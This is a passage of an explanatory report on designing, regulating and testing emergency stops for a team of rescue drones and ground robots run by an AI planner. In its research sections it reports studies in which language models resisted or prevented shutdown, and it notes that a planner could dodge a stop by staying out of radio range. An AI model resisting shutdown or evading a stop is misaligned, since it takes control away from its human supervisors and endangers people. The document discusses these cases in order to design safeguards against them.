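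Some disobedience can be useful for ordinary orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers what they want can outperform one that follows orders literally. But it performs worse if its model of the person is wrong, and the researchers suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. The case for leaving out the robot's judgement altogether is stronger for a stop order, because people need the stop most when that judgement is faulty.

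Two papers also treat stopping separately from the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function can meet all the usual requirements for accepting correction, and proposes separate safety rewards that take priority over the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on what the robot is doing.

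### Language models that plan for robots

A language model that reassigns tasks usually doesn't learn during the mission, so the proofs about learning don't apply to it directly. But it reads a record of events, and if the record lists four halts in Mill Street, its next plan may leave the street out. The record should therefore give the reason for each halt and show when that reason no longer applies.

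The original problem can return when developers train the next version. If they reward a model for completing missions, a mission that a supervisor halted scores badly even if the plan was good. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses *policy search*, which adjusts behaviour directly to increase rewards. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

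The off-switch game offers little reassurance about language models either, because nobody can identify any part of one that accounts for uncertainty about what people want. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026) reports that a language model controlling a robot sometimes prevented the robot's shutdown, and did so less often when told to allow shutdown.

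Researchers disagree about what such behaviour means. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier Palisade test that involved no robot and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. The model stopped resisting when the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews a study of 13 models, three of which resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When asked to comply, two of the three resisted in 2% of runs or fewer, but the third still resisted in 72%. He argues that such results are weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

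He may be right about catastrophes, but a rescue service has a narrower concern. A drone that keeps flying towards a helicopter is just as dangerous if its planner merely misunderstood the instructions. Clear instructions are worth writing, but tests can't show that they always work. Even if a model obeys all 100 test orders, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

### A stop that doesn't need the planner

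The stop must therefore not depend on the planner. Carey recommends a small, simple module that monitors for shutdown commands and can override everything else, ideally with code that engineers can verify. In the flood team, the stop order should go from the radio to this module, which brings the robot to its safe state. The planner is notified afterwards and can't delay or cancel the stop, change the module's code or settings, or switch off its radio or power.

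Even with this separation, a planner can avoid the stop without touching it, like Carey's robot that goes around the switch. A drone might learn that it finishes more cells behind a hill, where no orders reach it. The drone's stored response to a lost link removes most of that advantage, provided the module, not the planner, runs the timer for missed heartbeats.

An independent stop also lets developers make the planner as capable as they can. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem that change the agent itself greatly reduce its performance. A separate module avoids much of that loss, but a simple one has little information about the mission. It may lack data on which ground robots depend on a drone's relay, or which roofs have flooded since take-off.

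The planner can supply some of this information without gaining control over the stop. It can suggest a landing place, but the module should accept only places from a list that people have approved. It can also request time to clean up, such as the time the relay drone needs before landing, but the module has to do the timing.

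## Legal requirements and acceptance tests

From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require part of this separation between planner and stop. Under the regulation, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could cause danger, even while the machine is learning. The start date comes from the consultancy APA Engineering's advice to manufacturers.

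### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The duties fall mainly on manufacturers, but a rescue service that builds a robot for its own use counts as a manufacturer. The regulation excludes aircraft, as well as machines specially designed for the police or the military. It therefore covers the flood team's two ground robots but not its six drones. The police exclusion depends on the machine's design, so an ordinary robot that a police force buys is apparently still covered.

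Under the regulation, a supervisor oversees an autonomous machine remotely without watching it all the time. The supervisory function may only allow the supervisor to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. Read strictly, this excludes sending a robot to a different house. A manufacturer could perhaps provide that as a separate planning function, but the service should ask about this before buying.

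Someone who steers the robot remotely is a "driver", and stricter rules apply. The robot must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the system detects a safety fault, or no validation signal arrives within a set time. The last condition in effect requires a heartbeat signal.

A remotely driven robot that loses its link must stop where it is, which could be a problem in a flood if the water is rising. For a robot in autonomous mode, the regulation requires that losing or regaining the connection causes no danger and no unexpected start. But an autonomous robot must not operate without an active supervisory function, and it is unclear whether backing out of a house counts as operating. The service should get the manufacturer's answer in writing before relying on a robot to withdraw by itself.

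Other provisions fit the procedures in earlier sections well:

- If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. More than one person can therefore stop a robot, but only one can drive it.
- An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may start protective movements. A firefighting robot could keep its water running and reverse.
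- If starting or stopping is safe only in a certain order, the control system must enforce that order.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record how its safety software reached its decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Logs of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years.

The closest thing to a rule for a whole team requires machines designed to work together to have stop controls that can also stop all related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running. This would probably cover two ground robots sold as a pair. The rule sets no time limit for the last robot to stop and doesn't require each robot to confirm that it has stopped. It also can't cover the relay drone, because it is an aircraft.

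### Which emergency robots the AI Act covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. These requirements suit a robot supervisor's controls, but Article 14 applies directly to few emergency robots.

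The Act lists uses that can make an AI system high-risk, including ranking emergency calls and dispatching police, firefighters or medical crews. Software that chooses which call a drone answers is therefore probably covered, but software that only flies the drone there probably isn't. National Law Review notes that the list also includes uses in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so a police drone's image analysis may be covered even if its flight controls are not.

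A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that other EU law regulates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, changed the rules for machinery, so Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in ground robots. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For drones, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules.

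The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger someone. A monitor that lands a drone in high wind would count. An auction that assigns search cells might not, though this is less clear if it can send two drones into the same height band.

High-risk uses on the list must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI in regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028. Providers and authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems that are intended for public authorities and already in use when the rules start. A rescue service could therefore use existing dispatch software for more than three years before Article 14 applies to it, unless the design changes significantly.

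The service itself, like any organisation that uses AI systems, must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of them, though it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### What US law requires

In the United States, the proposed Part 108 rules would replace most case-by-case FAA waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight with general conditions. According to AIN (2026), the FAA intends the rules to cover uses from package delivery to "civic interest", and a companion Part 146 would cover companies that provide supporting services. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, explains that operators would need approval for the area they fly in and would normally stay below 400 feet. Operators of larger fleets would also need a training programme and extra safety procedures.

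The FAA proposed its Part 108 rule in August 2025 and missed a deadline of 1 February 2026. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over whether drones or crewed aircraft must give way at low altitude. According to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026), the FAA sent a final version to the White House for review on 10 July without making its contents public. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still under review on 3 December, four days before another deadline. Until the rule takes effect, agencies have to rely on waivers.

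The flood team can keep its procedure despite the dispute. Even if the final rule gives drones the right of way in some places, the service can order them to give way to every helicopter.

A waiver permits an agency to fly but doesn't show that it is ready. Damman, an airline pilot who advises public safety agencies, makes this point in *How an aviation mindset can strengthen drone as first responder programs*. The FAA requires documented training before it grants a waiver for *shielded operations*, which are flights close to buildings or other obstacles that crewed aircraft avoid. Damman recommends more, including written criteria for cancelling a flight and regular practice in handling lost links. Airlines retrain their pilots every six to twelve months, which would be a sensible interval for a rescue service too.

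### Law and voluntary standards

Much of what an agency should do comes from standards that are legally binding only if a law, a contract or the agency's own policy adopts them. NFPA 2400, from the US National Fire Protection Association, covers how a public safety agency organises its drone programme, what its pilots must be able to do, and how it maintains the aircraft. The NWCG's wildfire standards, which require drone pilots to get clearance and give way to crewed aircraft, likewise apply only in agencies that adopt them.

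A voluntary standard can still have legal weight. In the EU, a machine that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it covers in the flood team |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | EU law, applies from January 2027 | the two ground robots |
| AI Act, Article 14 | EU law, applies from December 2027 at the earliest | software that ranks emergency calls |
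| FAA rules and waivers | US law | the drones and their pilots |
| Part 108 | US proposal under final review | drones beyond the pilot's sight |
| ISO 13850 | voluntary | the ground robots' emergency stop |
| NFPA 2400 | voluntary unless adopted | the drone programme and its staff |
| NWCG standards | binding in agencies that adopt them | drones at wildfires |

None of these texts sets a test for the team as a whole. A single stop order goes to both ground robots, which product law covers, and drones, which aviation law covers. Nobody has to show that all eight robots stop safely together, so the service has to set that test itself.

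### Seven tests, in order

The tests below start with the cheapest and safest. The service should begin each test only after the team has passed the previous one. The pass marks are based on the flood team's figures, so another team would need its own.

| Test | What the service does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation with injected faults | Breaks each robot at each stage of the plan, with one fault and then two | Every robot reaches a safe state, and no unsearched cell is marked as finished |
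| 2. One robot | Orders stops at full speed, including some with the planner frozen | A drone stops within 25.5 m in still air |
| 3. Whole team | Stops all eight robots in mid-search, with a ground robot relying on a relay | The last robot is safe within 70 s, and no task is lost |
| 4. Lost link during a stop | Cuts the radio after only some robots have received the order | Each robot out of contact starts its stored response within 4 s of its last heartbeat |
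| 5. Partial restart | Orders five robots to start, one of them with an outdated plan | Only the four with the right plan move |
| 6. Disputed orders | Has three people give conflicting orders from a script | A stop order always wins, and within 30 s all three agree on what each robot is doing |
| 7. Tired operators | Announces a takeover at a random moment late in a long shift | The supervisor names the drone's height, charge and nearest obstacle within 20 s |

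Simulation is the only practical way to test combinations of faults. Nine kinds of danger and eight robots give up to 72 single faults and 2,556 pairs. Testing each pair at six points in the mission takes 15,336 runs, which a computer can do easily but which is far too many for field trials.

In the whole-team test, the service should time the slowest robot against the 70-second limit, which is the 80 seconds of warning before the helicopter arrives minus a 10-second margin. If seven robots are safe after 20 seconds and the eighth after 200, the average is 42.5 seconds, which would look like a pass even though one robot was 130 seconds late. A radio call can take the place of a real helicopter, and the first trials should take place over an empty field with a safety pilot for each drone.

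A task counts as lost if its saved record is missing or would make the team skip unsearched ground. Having to repeat up to 150 metres of a drone's track, the most progress it can lose between saves, doesn't make the task lost.

The lost-link test should also include restoring the radio link while the robots are stopped. A robot that moves when the link returns has failed, even if it stopped perfectly. In the restart test, a *wrong restart* is any movement by a robot that has the wrong plan or has no start order naming it specifically. In some trials, the instructor should also leave one reason for the stop unresolved to check that the software keeps the robots stopped.

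The last two tests measure people as much as machines, so participants shouldn't know when the conflicting orders or the takeover will come. The service should also time each supervisor when rested, because a slow takeover late in a shift may reflect a confusing display more than tiredness. Supervisors shouldn't fly drones over people during the fatigue drill, because they may be too tired to do so safely.

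### How many trials are enough

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the service needs enough trials to make that chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of one failure in 1,000, that means 2,995 trials without a failure. Each trial in the next table is assumed to take 10 minutes, including the reset.

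| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed if one may fail | Time with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 499 hours |

The service must decide before testing whether it will allow a failure. If it sets a limit of 299 trials but keeps testing whenever one fails, it gives itself extra chances to pass. If engineers fix the fault, the count should restart from zero, since the earlier trials tested different software.

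A realistic programme could aim for a failure rate of 1 in 100 in the machine tests and 1 in 10 in the tests of people. It would need 299 single-robot trials for each of the two types of robot, 299 trials for each of tests 3 to 5, and 29 for each of the last two tests. If a single-robot trial takes 2 minutes and every other trial takes 10, the field work would take about 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks, not counting the long shifts needed to tire the operators.

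Whether a failure rate of 1 in 100 is good enough depends on how often the service stops the team. With 20 whole-team stops a year, that rate means an average of one failure every five years. A rate of 1 in 1,000 means an average of one every 50 years, but proving it takes more than 12 working weeks for that test alone.

Even a team well within the limit could fail the longer test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, one-tenth of the limit, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials.

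Testers who count robot stops instead of team stops to save time get 3,000 stops from 375 whole-team trials, but these show only that each robot fails less than once in 1,000 stops. If eight robots each fail at that rate, independently, at least one will fail in about 1 in 125 team stops. But the stops aren't independent, since one burst of interference can affect all eight robots.

The same caution applies to the 29 takeovers. If three supervisors do all of them, the service learns little about how other supervisors would perform. Likewise, 299 stops in one field on calm days provide little evidence about stopping on a street in a storm. The trials should include wind, darkness, weak batteries and poor radio contact in roughly the proportions the service expects.

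### Why simulation can't supply the rest

A computer could run 2,995 simulated stops overnight, but they would test only the causes of failure that the programmers put into the simulation. A million runs without a failure would show that those causes make a stop fail less than about three times in a million, provided that the simulator models them correctly. Even if the team has also completed 299 field trials without a failure, the causes left out of the simulator could still make almost 1 stop in 100 fail.

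Real accidents often have causes of this kind. In the earlier examples, a worn motor may have distorted a drone's position estimate, an old altitude limit stayed in place after a move to Hawaii, and a pilot ordered a hold with no drones selected. An engineer can add each of these to a simulator afterwards, but the next accident may have a cause that nobody has thought of.

Simulation still helps engineers find faults and choose which field trials to run. The service can also use field trials to check the simulator. If the simulator predicts that the last robot will be safe after 40 seconds and the real team takes 60, the engineers should find out why before they trust its other predictions.

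A second approach is to combine two safeguards. Suppose the radio stop and the response to a lost link each fail less than once in 100 attempts. Multiplying the rates to claim that both fail together less than once in 10,000 is valid only if the failures are independent. A crash in a module that both depend on would disable them together. The service would therefore need to test the combination, which again requires a large number of trials.

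### What Skydio's landing figures show

Skydio's docking reliability is easier to measure because docking happens on every flight. Bry says failed dockings have fallen from about 1 flight in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and Police1 reports that the company is aiming for 1 in 10,000. The drone can often land safely somewhere else, so a failed docking isn't necessarily a crash.

The improvement is plausible, but the report gives no flight counts, so the precision of the failure rate is unknown. If the current figure came from 3 failures in 3,000 flights, the true rate could be from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. If it came from 100 failures in 100,000 flights, the range would narrow to about 1 in 1,230 to 1 in 820. The rate also depends on flying conditions, since a fleet that stays in its docks on windy days will have fewer failed landings.

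Proving that drones meet the goal of 1 failure in 10,000 landings would take 29,956 landings without a failure. A fleet of 168 drones that each fly ten times a day makes that many in 18 days. A rescue service that stops its team 20 times a year would need about 1,500 years.

The service can shorten this by making stops part of ordinary training. If the team trains twice a week and practises four whole-team stops each time, it reaches 299 in about 38 weeks. Ten services with the same robots and software could together reach 2,995 in the same time if they all record stops the same way. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports that participants in an FAA trial programme together logged more than 70,000 flights in its first phase, and that the next phase will include public safety missions. If participants also recorded every stop order and how long the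 drone took to become safe, they could produce evidence that no single agency could produce alone.

Shared results remain useful only while the equipment stays much the same, so a major software update or a new drone model calls for new trials. US agencies may have to change models because the Federal Communications Commission has proposed banning the import and sale of certain foreign-made drones, including swarming and thermal-imaging models, according to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones*.

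### A checklist for the flood search

The supervisor can keep this page beside the screen. It assumes that the team has passed all seven tests.

| When | Check | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The flight permissions cover this area, this height and this number of drones | supervisor |
| | Everyone knows who may stop the robots, who may restart them and who coordinates the airspace | incident commander |
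| | A second person is ready to oversee the other seven robots if the supervisor has to fly one | incident commander |
| | Each robot has a safe state for each danger, and each drone has its own landing place and lost-link height | supervisor |
| | All eight plan codes match, and a known street corner is in the right place on the map | second person |
| | All eight robots confirm a test stop | supervisor |
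| During the search | Each drone can still get home against the strongest likely headwind | software, with an alert to the supervisor |
| | No cell has gone too long without progress | supervisor |
| When a trigger appears | The stop goes to all eight robots unless the supervisor has chosen which ones keep running | supervisor |
| | The relay drone lands last, within 70 seconds of the order | software |
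| | Every silent robot counts as moving, and the helicopter crew knows where it may be | supervisor |
| | The base has a copy of the saved record | software |
| Before a restart | Every reason for the stop has ended, and the gusts are below the restart limit | supervisor |
| | Each robot has passed its checks and has enough charge for its task and the trip home | supervisor |
| | The supervisor and the incident commander both approve, and so does the airspace coordinator if aircraft caused the stop | all three |
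| | One drone starts first, and each of the others waits for a start order in its own name | supervisor |
| After a manual flight | Temporary settings are back to normal, and the robot has confirmed its next action | supervisor |
| After the mission | Every cell marked as finished has a track to prove it | second person |
| | The log shows each stop, the time until the last robot was safe, and anything that nearly went wrong | supervisor |
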